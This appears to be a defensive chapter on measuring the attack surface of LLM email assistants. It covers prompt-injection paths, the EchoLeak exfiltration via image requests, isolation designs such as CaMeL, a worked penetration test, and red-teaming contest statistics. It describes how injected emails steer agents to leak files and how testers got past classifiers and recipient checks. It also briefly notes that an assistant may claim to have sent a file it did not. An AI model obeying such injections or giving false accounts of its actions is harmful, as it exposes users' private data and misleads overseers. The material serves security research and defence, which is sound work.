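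These comparisons fit what people had observed, but the researchers chose the weights by judgement, and they warn against relying on the total. If one system has 50 openings of one kind and none of another, and a second system has the reverse, equal weights give them the same total, though their risks may be very different. The total also doesn't account for interactions, so a socket opened by an administrator's program counts the same as one opened by an ordinary user's. Howard and colleagues recommend comparing versions of the same system, one kind of opening at a time. They consider it a big mistake to compare Windows with Linux, because both the openings and the likely attackers differ.

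### Damage potential and effort

*An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) replaced the list of Windows features with categories that apply to any software. Entry points are the methods (pieces of program code) that receive data from outside, and exit points are the methods that send data out. Channels are the connections an attacker uses to reach these methods. Untrusted data items are stored objects that both the attacker and the system can use, such as a file that the attacker changes and the program later reads.

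Each of these contributes its damage potential divided by the effort of using it. Tamimi and Lee (2018), who adapted the measure to power grids in *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain how to obtain the two numbers. Damage potential depends on the privilege with which a method runs, or on the type of channel or data. Effort depends on the access rights an attacker must acquire first. The result is three sums, which Manadhata and Wing keep separate:

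⟨ Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i) ⟩

Here d is damage potential, e is effort, m runs over the entry and exit points, c over the channels, and i over the untrusted data items.

Suppose, with invented scores, that a small server has one method that runs as administrator and can be called by anyone (5/1 = 5), and another that runs as an ordinary user and requires a login (3/3 = 1). It also has one open channel (1/1 = 1) and one file that only administrators can change (1/4 = 0.25). Adding the scores for methods, channels and files separately gives a measure of ⟨6, 1, 0.25⟩. A competitor that scores ⟨4, 2, 0.25⟩ is better on methods and worse on channels, so the developer has to decide which matters more for her purpose.

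Manadhata and Wing supported the measure with three exploratory studies, which used Microsoft's security bulletins, a survey of Linux administrators, and patches for open-source software. The studies give reasonable grounds for including methods, channels and data, but they don't establish that a system with a lower score suffers fewer attacks in use.

### Smaller surfaces and safer systems

Nayak, Marino and colleagues objected in *Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others* (2014) that nobody had validated attack surface measures on systems in everyday use. They proposed measuring the "exercised" attack surface, the number of distinct vulnerabilities that attackers try to exploit on one computer in one month. Their data came from nearly 300 million reports by Symantec's security software on more than six million computers over four years.

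Attackers used only 15% of the known vulnerabilities in Windows, Internet Explorer, Microsoft Office and Adobe Reader, and no more than 35% of those in any one product. An estimated 93% or more of Windows and Internet Explorer users would go four years without an attack on that product, compared with 50% of Adobe Reader users. The existence of a vulnerability is therefore a weak guide to how often attackers will try to exploit it. The reports covered attempts that Symantec's software recognised and blocked, so they exclude attacks it didn't recognise.

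Past attacks are also an uncertain guide to future ones. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) points out that attackers may later target a part of the surface they have so far ignored. This matters especially for language-model assistants, which are too new to have a long record of attacks.

A smaller attack surface doesn't necessarily make a system safer. Nayak and colleagues also noted that adding a security mechanism to an operating system can enlarge the surface and still make the system more secure. Pendleton and colleagues observed that uninstalling security software shrinks the surface, because there is less code for an attacker to reach, but doesn't necessarily improve security.

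Field data can't easily separate the two effects. *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces* (Dumitraș, 2014) reports that attackers exploited a smaller share of the known vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer after version 7. That version removed several old technologies, which reduced the attack surface, but it also introduced a sandbox, which limits what malicious code can do once it gets in. Either change could explain the improvement. Removing an opening that nobody needs is still a safe choice, because everything else stays the same. A count of openings is much less useful for deciding whether to replace one design with another or add a defence.

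### When the interface is language

A conventional program accepts input in a particular format at particular places, and each input reaches only the code written to handle it. A language model can process any text, so every source an assistant reads is an entry point, including file names, product descriptions and the quoted messages at the bottom of an email. Text from any of these sources becomes part of the sequence from which the model produces every tool request, so a single source can reach every tool.

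*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of attacks on AI agents, gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to find and install a popular project (Dehghantanha, 2026). An attacker has planted an instruction in the project's description. The assistant reads the description and then runs a command that downloads the attacker's program. The description and the command line are connected only because the same model reads one and operates the other, so there is no connecting code that a reviewer could inspect and remove.

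The older measures therefore need new scales. In Tamimi and Lee's scheme, a connection's exposure is 1/(1 + t), where t is a score of up to 10 for encryption, key exchange, hashing and use of a cable. A wireless connection with no protection has an exposure of 1, and a wired one with the best protection has 1/11. This scale suits a power grid, where the danger is that somebody tampers with messages on the way, but it makes no sense for the email assistant, because the stranger's message can arrive intact over a perfectly encrypted connection and still be an attack.

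Their treatment of impact applies better to AI assistants. They count every connection between a trusted and an untrusted part of the system as an attack path, and assume that an attacker who takes over a program can manipulate all the data the program's privileges allow it to manipulate. An assistant's developer should make the same assumption about a model that has read a stranger's text, as David C of the NCSC advises.

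Several recent schemes list the attack surfaces of language-model agents. Dehghantanha identifies ten along an agent's pipeline and groups attacks by entry point, such as retrieved documents, tools, stored memory, messages between agents, and software from suppliers. For each group, the survey records what the attacker needs beforehand and how long the effect lasts. An instruction planted in a chat may disappear with the session, while one in the agent's memory can return weeks later, much like Manadhata and Wing's untrusted data items. The survey also includes graphs that trace the path from the attacker's content to the unsafe action and mark where a defence could interrupt it. Its proposed measures, such as an "unsafe action rate", are calculated from records of what an agent did. They depend on the model and attacks tested as well as on the surface, so a low value doesn't mean that the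 surface has few openings.

Shahriar and colleagues, who reviewed 274 papers, define the attack surface as the set of channels through which an attacker can reach an agent. They found many tests of attacks through the user's query and tool results, but very few of attacks through messages between agents or an agent's review of its own work. A channel may therefore have no reported attacks because few people have tested it.

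*Risky-Bench*, by Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), measures how often attacks succeed on different surfaces. It covers agents that order food, assist in shops and book travel, with 150 tasks for each of five surfaces. An attack counts as successful if the agent breaks the safety rule being tested. Across all 750 tasks, the attack success rate ranged from 25% to 60% for the seven agents. But the attacker's assumed access differs greatly between surfaces. On one, the attacker can only plant text in the agent's surroundings, such as in a product description, while on another the attacker can rewrite the developer's instructions.

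In the shop tests, planted text succeeded in 16% of tasks against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14% against Gemini 3 Flash. Attackers who controlled tool results or the developer's instructions had success rates above 80% against several agents. The overall average weights both kinds of attacker equally, so the developer of an email assistant should look mainly at the results for planted text. She still has to work out from her application's design which private data and actions a stranger could reach, because these rates don't measure that.

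### Counting the assistant's paths

The assistant reads text from three untrusted sources. The first is messages from strangers. The second is messages from the user's known contacts, because an attacker may have broken into a contact's mailbox, or a contact may forward a stranger's text without noticing what it contains. The third is the user's private files, some of which contain outsiders' writing, such as a contract she saved from a supplier's email.

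An injection from any of these three sources can make the assistant send a harmful message. The message can contain something from the mailbox, something from the private files, or only the attacker's own words, as with the forged invoice for the accounts department. It can go to an address the user has never dealt with or to one in her address book. Three sources, three kinds of content and two kinds of recipient give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 paths.

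Now the developer adds a deterministic control that allows mail only to addresses in the address book. This removes the nine paths to unknown addresses, however the injection is worded. Next, she splits the assistant in two. One part reads strangers' mail and can no longer search the files, while the other does the rest of the work. This removes one of the remaining paths, the one from a stranger's email through the private files to a known address.

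| Untrusted source | Paths at first | After limiting recipients | After also removing file access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' emails | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Known contacts' emails | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Files with outsiders' text | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 9 | 8 |

The second change may be worth more than the count suggests, because the count gives every path the same weight. Anyone can send the user an email, while breaking into a supplier's mailbox takes work, so a path from strangers' mail is more exposed than the others. The order of the changes also affects how many paths each one closes. If the developer had removed file access first, she would have closed two paths, including the one in the original attack, where the stranger asked for a private document to be sent to an outside address.

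The eight remaining paths differ just as much. A stranger who makes the assistant send part of the mailbox to one of the user's colleagues may cause embarrassment, but doesn't receive the mail. A thief who controls the mailbox of a supplier in the user's address book does receive what the assistant sends there, so the limit on recipients doesn't stop him. The developer could close this path by also blocking file search when the assistant handles mail from known contacts, but the assistant could then no longer answer a supplier's question about a contract.

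Splitting the system removes a path from the count only if injected instructions can't pass from one part to the other. If the part that reads mail from strangers writes a free-text summary and passes it to the part with file access, the summary can carry an injection, and the path still counts. The developer can restrict what passes between the parts to fixed fields, such as a date, an amount, and a category from a short list. An attacker could still cause a mistake with a false date, but couldn't use these fields to instruct the other part to search for a salary file.

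Because the count is found by multiplying, each addition raises it more than it would raise Howard's sum. One more source, such as calendar invitations from outsiders, would have added six paths to the original 18. The count covers only harm done by sending mail, so it leaves out false summaries. A list of paths is probably more useful to the developer than the total, since she can ask who could use each path, what they would gain, and which code would stop them.

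### EchoLeak

The list is only as complete as the developer's knowledge of how data can leave. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a person's mail, files and chats. An outsider could send an employee an email that later caused Copilot to leak private data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time of the disclosure and said it knew of no affected customers.

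The attack passed through the mailbox, the search that collects material for Copilot's answers, the model, the display of the answer, and a Microsoft web service that the display trusted. Copilot had a classifier for injections and a check on links in its output, and Aim's researchers got past both. A program that displays an image from the internet has to request it from a server, and that request can carry data out, so the attack did not require Copilot to have a tool for sending data to outsiders.

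If the email assistant shows its summaries in a window that loads images from the internet, the count above is too low. An attacker can then use any of the three sources to send out mailbox or file contents through an image request, which adds six paths and brings the original total to 24. Limiting the recipients of mail has no effect on these six. After both of the developer's changes, 13 paths remain rather than eight. She can remove the extra paths by making the window display only plain text or images stored within the application, which is a small loss for the user.

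EchoLeak also shows why reviewing components one at a time isn't enough. A search that includes strangers' mail and an answer that can display images are each harmless without the other, but together they can let a stranger's email send private data out through an image.

### Does a filter shrink the surface?

Adding a classifier filter in front of the assistant leaves all 18 original paths in place. Strangers can still write to the user, the model still receives every email the filter passes, and the tools can still do everything they could before. The filter only makes the paths harder to use. In Nasr and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search program needed more attempts to get past a filter but usually still succeeded.

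This seems to match the ratio of damage potential to effort, because the filter raises the effort. But Manadhata and Wing base effort on access rights, which are fairly stable because an attacker either has an administrator's password or doesn't. The effort of finding wording that passes a classifier varies from one attacker to the next, and it falls sharply once someone publishes wording that works. A developer who entered a filter's miss rate into the formula would calculate a smaller attack surface, but an adaptive attacker can change that rate.

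The limit on recipients is also a runtime filter, but it does shrink the attack surface, because no wording can change its result. So the useful distinction between checks is whether the attacker's text can influence the result.

Attackers can target a classifier or judge with injections addressed to it, as in Buono's demonstration, but also in other ways. If the filter opens attachments, a bug in the code that reads a file format could let an attacker run his own program. If it visits links to see where they lead, its requests can also carry data out. An attacker may also want the filter to block legitimate messages. Suppose a filter, like Munirathinam's, becomes stricter towards a source after several near misses. If the application doesn't verify senders, an attacker could forge suspicious emails from a supplier until the filter blocks the supplier's real ones.

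Removing the filter would shrink the attack surface as measured by a simple count of exposed code, as in Pendleton and colleagues' example of the uninstalled security software. But removing it would usually be a bad decision, since filters do stop crude attacks. A better precaution is to give the filter as little power as possible. If it can only return a verdict and has no tools, network access or stored mail, the worst a successful attack on it can do is produce a wrong verdict.

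### Designs that remove paths

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) proposes a general rule that once a model has read untrusted text, the application must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees, and each makes the assistant less flexible.

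The strictest design is the action selector, in which the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. An email assistant built this way could archive newsletters at the user's request, but it couldn't summarise anything. Plan-then-execute designs, which Nasr and colleagues did not test, are less strict. If the user asks the assistant to send her manager a summary of today's messages, an injection can falsify the summary but can't add a second recipient, because the plan was fixed before the model read any mail.

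A map-reduce design uses a separate model call for each email and allows only a restricted answer, such as whether the email contains an invoice. The application then combines the answers. An injection in one email can falsify the answer for that email but can't affect the others. Context minimisation removes text from the model's input once it is no longer needed. For example, the application can turn a customer's question into a database query and then delete the question, so that instructions hidden in it can't influence the reply.

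The remaining two designs divide the work between models with different permissions. In the dual-model design, which Willison suggested in 2023, a privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, as in "send summary 1 to the user", without receiving their contents. In a code-then-execute design, the privileged model writes a complete program for the task, and ordinary software runs it.

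*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which combines these two ideas and also records where data came from. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the latest contract to the address in her accountant's last email. The privileged model turns her request into a short program that finds the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, finds the contract and sends it. A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the developer's security policy.

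An injection in the accountant's email can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the email. It can still make the quarantined model return a false address. The interpreter's labels record that the address came from an email and that the contract is private, so the policy can block the transfer or require the user's approval first. A plan-then-execute design without labels would have sent the contract to the attacker.

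With such a design, the number of open paths depends on the task. If the user asks only for a summary, the program contains no command to send mail, and all 18 paths are closed while it runs. If she also wants replies to anything urgent, the program must send mail, and a stranger can get a reply by making his message appear urgent. When the quarantined model drafts each reply from a single email, the reply can't contain the contents of any other email or of the private files. If the program gives the model more of the mailbox to improve the replies, the path to private data reopens, and the policy is the only remaining defense.

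Debenedetti and colleagues used AgentDojo to measure how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, the agent with CaMeL completed 67% of the ordinary tasks. In a revised version a few months later, it completed 77%, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. This loss is much smaller than in Nasr and colleagues' tests of PIGuard, which roughly halved the share of completed tasks. The comparison is rough because the models and set-ups differed.

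CaMeL's developers describe its security as provable, but as with the list of addresses, the guarantee depends on the quality of the rules. Somebody has to write a policy for every tool, and a user who receives too many approval requests will start agreeing without reading them. The design also doesn't protect against a false summary, because the quarantined model has to read the attacker's text to summarise it.

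Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined the drawbacks of their six designs through ten example applications rather than a benchmark, so most of the designs have no comparable figures. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for particular tasks. An assistant that only sorts invoices needs far fewer sources and actions than one that does whatever its user asks, and its developer can list in advance nearly everything it should be able to do.

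## What a penetration test shows and what it cannot show

The guarantees of these designs hold only if the running system matches the design. A developer can check this by commissioning a penetration test, in which authorized testers spend a limited time trying to break one deployed system and then report the flaws they find so that the developer can fix them.

### Penetration tests and their relatives

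*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for NIST, describes penetration testers who imitate real attackers and look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one would. The guide predates today's chatbots, but the method applies to them too. A vulnerability scan costs less than a penetration test. It uses a program to compare a system's software and settings with a database of known flaws and list possible matches, many of them false alarms. A penetration tester confirms that a flaw exists by exploiting it.

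"Red teaming" is a looser term. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed how the AI industry uses it and found significant open questions about what it means. They warned that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater". The table follows common usage, but real projects often mix the types.

| | Aim | Scope | What testers know | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
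| Vulnerability scan | List possible known flaws | Many machines, automatically | Network addresses, sometimes a login | A list that somebody must check |
| Benchmark | Compare models or filters | A fixed set of tasks and attacks | The test set, but not a particular company's system | A score |
| Penetration test | Confirm ways to break one system | One deployed system, for days or weeks | Anything from an address to the full design | Findings with evidence and suggested repairs |
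| Red teaming | Discover what could go wrong | A model or product, often including harms other than security | Varies | Findings, sometimes new categories of harm |
| Bug bounty | Get outsiders to report flaws | Whatever the published rules allow, with no fixed end | Mostly what the public knows | Separate reports, each for a reward |

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. Its report, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), explains that a benchmark makes models easy to compare but measures only harms that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes much more human work, but it can find harms that no benchmark covers yet. A lack of reports to a bug bounty is hard to interpret, because the company can't tell whether a hundred skilled people looked for flaws or none did.

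### A test of the email assistant

Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers return from attack to discovery whenever they learn something new. Suppose the company that runs the email assistant hires two testers for two weeks. The developer has already limited recipients to the address book and blocked file searches by the part of the assistant that reads strangers' mail. All results of this test are invented.

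A manager with the authority to permit the test signs a document that lists what the testers may attack, when, and at what point they must stop. The company can't permit a break-in to a real supplier's mailbox, so the testers invent a supplier and the user adds it to her address book. The testers work mainly on a copy of the system filled with made-up mail, which protects the user's private data. But a copy usually differs from the live system in some settings, and Scarfone and colleagues warn that testers can miss flaws for this reason. The testers therefore plan to repeat the important attacks on the live system with a dummy account.

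The company also has to decide how much to tell the testers. A real outside attacker starts with almost no information but has no deadline. If the two testers spent their first week working out which filter is running, they would have only a week left to attack it, so the developer gives them the design and access to the filter's scores. She doesn't tell the staff who monitor the logs about the last two days of testing, because she wants to learn whether they notice an attack. Scarfone and colleagues call this covert testing and point out that it is slower and finds fewer flaws.

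**Mapping.** The developer gives the testers her list of eight open paths, and they compare it with the running system. They find that the summary window loads images from the internet, which adds five paths. They also consult a checklist from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security. Its AI Testing Guide contains 32 named tests, including tests for indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data and the limits on an agent's actions. According to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, version 1.0 came out in November 2025 and covers the application, the model, the data and the infrastructure. A checklist helps testers avoid forgetting an area, but completing it doesn't prove that they have found everything.

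Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm an attacker could do and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it. The testers choose two goals: getting a private document to an outside address, and getting a forged invoice to the accounts department in the user's name. They place a harmless document with a unique marker among the user's files so that they can recognise it if it reaches the outside address.

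The testers begin with simple attacks, which Bullwinkel and colleagues found often work as well as elaborate ones. A model can respond differently to the same text each time, so the testers repeat promising attempts and record how often each succeeds. In 300 attempts from strangers' addresses, the marked document never leaves the company.

Then one of the testers notices that whenever the user replies to someone, the mail program adds that person to her address book. He sends her an ordinary question, she answers it herself, and he becomes a known contact. The assistant is now allowed to send him mail, and it handles his messages with the part that can search files. Four of his next 50 attempts deliver the document. A convenience setting in another program has bypassed both of the developer's repairs, although the address check's code contains no error.

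The testers count a success only when the marked document reaches their outside mailbox, because an assistant may write that it has sent a file when it hasn't, and a check may stop a request that the model did make. They also find that the logs record the filter's verdicts but not the assistant's actions, so after a real theft nobody could have worked out which email caused it.

**Report, repair and retest.** The report describes the attack's path and effect, the access the attacker needed, the four successes in 50 attempts, and a suggested repair. It also lists what the testers didn't try. The developer creates a separate list of approved recipients that only the user can change, makes the assistant treat everyone else as a stranger, and has the log record more actions. Adding the successful emails to the filter's deny-list would stop those emails but leave the weakness in place. The testers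 then repeat the original attack, try new variants, and check that the assistant can still answer ordinary mail.

### What the filter's log leaves out

A filter can record what it blocks, but an attack it misses looks like a harmless email in its log, so nobody can calculate the miss rate from the log alone. Testers can measure it because they know which emails were attacks. If they send 40 attacks and the filter blocks 36, it has missed four. They can then trace those four through the rest of the system to learn whether the model followed them, whether the action check stopped the result and whether anyone noticed.

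Some of the most useful findings from a penetration test have little to do with the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an AI service for processing video and found that an outdated component let an attacker reach the service's internal network with a specially made file. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. A prompt injection filter would have had nothing to detect. In another operation, the team combined prompt injections with the system's ability to run code and extracted private user data. A test of the model alone would not have shown that the system made this possible.

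Scarfone and colleagues add that testing is less likely than a review of documents and settings to uncover weaknesses in policy and configuration. For example, the testers found the setting that fills the address book partly by luck, while someone who read through the mail program's configuration would probably have found it on the first day.

### Three hundred failures

One confirmed theft proves that the tested version has a weakness. The 300 failed attempts from strangers' addresses prove much less.

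As before, n independent attempts that each have a chance p of success all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Here p is unknown, and its 95% upper bound is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 attempts all fail, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, the chance of 300 failures would have been less than 5%. The true rate may be far below 1%, or zero.

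If the true success rate is at the upper bound of 1%, an attacker who makes 300 attempts, as the testers did, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper bound on that chance to 5%, the testers would need to make about 17,500 attempts without a success.

The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent, and rewordings of one email often are not. If the testers made 30 slight variations of each of ten emails, in the worst case they learned only as much as they would from ten attempts, which gives a bound of 26%.

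The bound also covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, and more attempts of the same kind can't remove this limit. The testers' 300 emails all came from people outside the address book, so the failed attempts gave no information about the attack from someone in it.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) discusses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose Auto Mode replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent, and 4% if the ten runs of each scenario count as one. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a new, targeted attack and succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of attempts.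 He had found a method that the 72 scenarios didn't include. His result doesn't show that the firm reported its results wrongly, or that most attacks on Claude Code work.

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a similar experience within a single test, a red team exercise by the security company Quarkslab against a pre-release version of a client's customer support assistant. The first 129 attempts tried in many different ways to make the assistant reveal something about itself, and all failed. The formula would give an upper bound of 2.3%. The team then turned to a different kind of request, and its second attempt produced internal data. The team eventually obtained a description of the assistant's components and tools, the output of its safety classifier, and internal procedures written for support staff. The developer's instructions never leaked in more than 200 attempts.

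The testers posed as an ordinary user, so their attack was closer to a jailbreak than to an indirect injection. El Yadini concludes that the only lasting fix is to filter the output, because the assistant's written rules covered only what users asked, not what it answered. That seems right for data the assistant needs to work. The client could also ask whether an assistant that talks to customers needs access to the staff procedures at all.

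Failed attacks are stronger evidence when the testers understand why they failed. If ordinary code checks each email recipient against a list, the developer can read the code and work out what it does with any email. The testers can then concentrate on routes around the check and on who can change the list. Nobody can read a classifier's parameters this way, so the testers have little evidence beyond the record of attempted attacks.

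### A contest against an email assistant

Two testers can miss a method, so a company can invite more people to try. In December 2024, Microsoft and several partners opened a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant much like the one in this example. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases.

Each participant wrote an email, which the organisers placed in a simulated mailbox. A simulated user then asked the assistant for a summary or asked it a question. The participant's goal was to make the assistant send a particular message to an outside address. In the two easier levels, the assistant always read the participant's email. In the two harder levels, a search also had to select that email from the mailbox. In the hardest level, the message also had to contain a confidential figure from another email.

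The assistant ran on either Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The defences included Spotlighting and three detectors: a commercial text classifier, a language model acting as judge, and TaskTracker, which uses a model's activations to check whether an email has changed the model's task. Some versions combined all of them. Participants knew which defence they faced and learned which stages each email had passed, but they never saw the assistant's reply.

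The table follows the submissions from the first phase that reached the assistant.

| | Not detected | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that reached the assistant | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant tried to send mail | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Right recipient | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Right content as well | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Fewer than 1% of all submissions succeeded completely. Without the detectors, another 21,400 would have met the attackers' goal, so the detectors stopped about seven out of eight emails that would otherwise have worked. The assistant tried to send mail in response to 19% of the detected emails but only 4% of the undetected ones. This fits PIShield's suggestion that evading a detector conflicts with controlling the model. However, some participants sent harmless emails to see how a detector would respond, and these probably lower the rate for undetected emails.

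The attackers did much better when success is counted by team. Abdelnabi and colleagues calculated the share of teams that eventually solved a challenge they had attempted. In the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, the share was 60% against the text classifier, 53% against Spotlighting, 44% against TaskTracker, 32% against the judge and 17% against all the defences combined. Combining the defences helped a great deal, but about one in six of the teams that tried still extracted the confidential figure.

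Teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against the classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge. A developer can use these figures to decide how many failed attempts from one source should trigger an alarm. But the counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 948 for the judge, so a few very persistent teams dominate the average and a median would be more useful. The averages also leave out teams that gave up, which makes every defence look easier to beat than it was.

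For the second phase, in spring 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody beat all the defences together when the model was GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but fewer people took part, and the organisers changed so much at once that they can't say which change mattered. With the contest's settings, the detectors together also flagged 10% of 1,000 ordinary emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too many for real use.

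Afterwards, they replayed contest attacks against models that participants had never targeted. The attacks succeeded 32% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 23% of the time against GPT-5 set to high reasoning. Both models had done much better on existing benchmarks, where attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time against MetaSecAlign and at most 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 on tests of agents. Those benchmarks used a few templates, while hundreds of people wrote the contest's attacks.

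### A contest against 22 models

A larger contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios. The participants tried to make the agents leak data, take forbidden actions, produce prohibited content or adopt goals that conflicted with their rules. Some attacks came directly from the user and others were indirect injections. The company Gray Swan hosted the contest, and the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Prizes totalled $171,800.

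More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The success rate per user session, which can include several attempts, was 12.7%. It was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. Indirect attacks that aimed at a forbidden action succeeded in 36.8% of sessions. The indirect figures are the relevant ones for the email assistant. Participants also got every model to break its rules in every type of behaviour tested.

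The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks worked in 20–60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they worked in nearly all scenarios for most models. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to attack. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, so a developer benefits more from testing with attacks that beat a strong model than with many easy ones.

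### Prizes, crowds and rules

Contest results depend on what the organisers reward. The agent contest paid partly for the total number of successes, so entrants had a reason to try any working attack on every model and scenario. Its organisers found groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across many scenarios, so there were fewer different weaknesses than the 62,000 successes. Microsoft's contest paid more for solving a challenge early or solving a difficult one. Teams often practised on one challenge and reused the method on the next, so their success rate there reflected the earlier practice as well as the defence. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore prefer to count teams.

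OpenAI's o3 joined the agent contest late, after participants had weeks of practice, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. Judging can also raise the measured success rate. In that contest, an automated judge made the first decision and experts reviewed appeals, but participants had no reason to appeal when the judge wrongly accepted an attack.

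A crowd tries a wider variety of attacks than a small team does, as Nasr and colleagues' competition also showed. Microsoft's contest gave feedback on every attempt and did not penalize failure, which makes attacks look easier than they usually are in practice.

Other rules had the opposite effect. The contest had only one main goal, sending an email, so it provides little evidence about false summaries or other harm. The organisers also published all submissions, which gave anyone with a method worth more to criminals than the prize a good reason not to enter.

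### Success by number of attempts

AI developers now publish figures of this kind in system cards, the documents describing a new model and its tests. The more useful cards give the chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker with one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With 100 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once 63% of the time.

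*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). The last column of the table below is calculated from the one-attempt rate, using the formula for independent attempts.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported success | If attempts were independent |
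|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The reported figures are always lower than the formula predicts, most likely because some scenarios resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly. An average can hide this variation. The newer benchmark has 28 scenarios, so an average of 2.0% could mean a 2% risk in each, or a 56% risk in one and none in the rest. The difference matters to a developer whose product resembles the weak scenario.

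TechFeed describes the newer benchmark as a set of 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. If the attacks are fixed in advance, 15 attempts means trying 15 items from a list, and an attacker who learns from each refusal might succeed more than 2.0% of the time.

Results differ widely between uses of the same model. The table's figures for Opus 4.6 are for a system without additional safeguards. VentureBeat reports that safeguards reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts even without safeguards. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack program succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. Both figures are well above the 0.5% for one attempt on the benchmark.

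The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, a large improvement over earlier models. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%, and attackers don't choose their scenarios at random.

Rates this low also mean that a benchmark is becoming less useful for finding weaknesses. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate close to zero even after 100 attempts on the benchmark built from the 2025 agent contest. According to TechFeed, the newer benchmark replaced it because Claude models had nearly reached its limit. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise reports that the company's latest models had saturated the common tests, and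 presents an automated attacker trained to find weaknesses those tests no longer reveal.

Most of these numbers come from the companies that sell the models. Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker, which it says it funds independently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia's model came last even though Nvidia helped develop some of the tracker's new tests, which is some reassurance that the tracker is independent.

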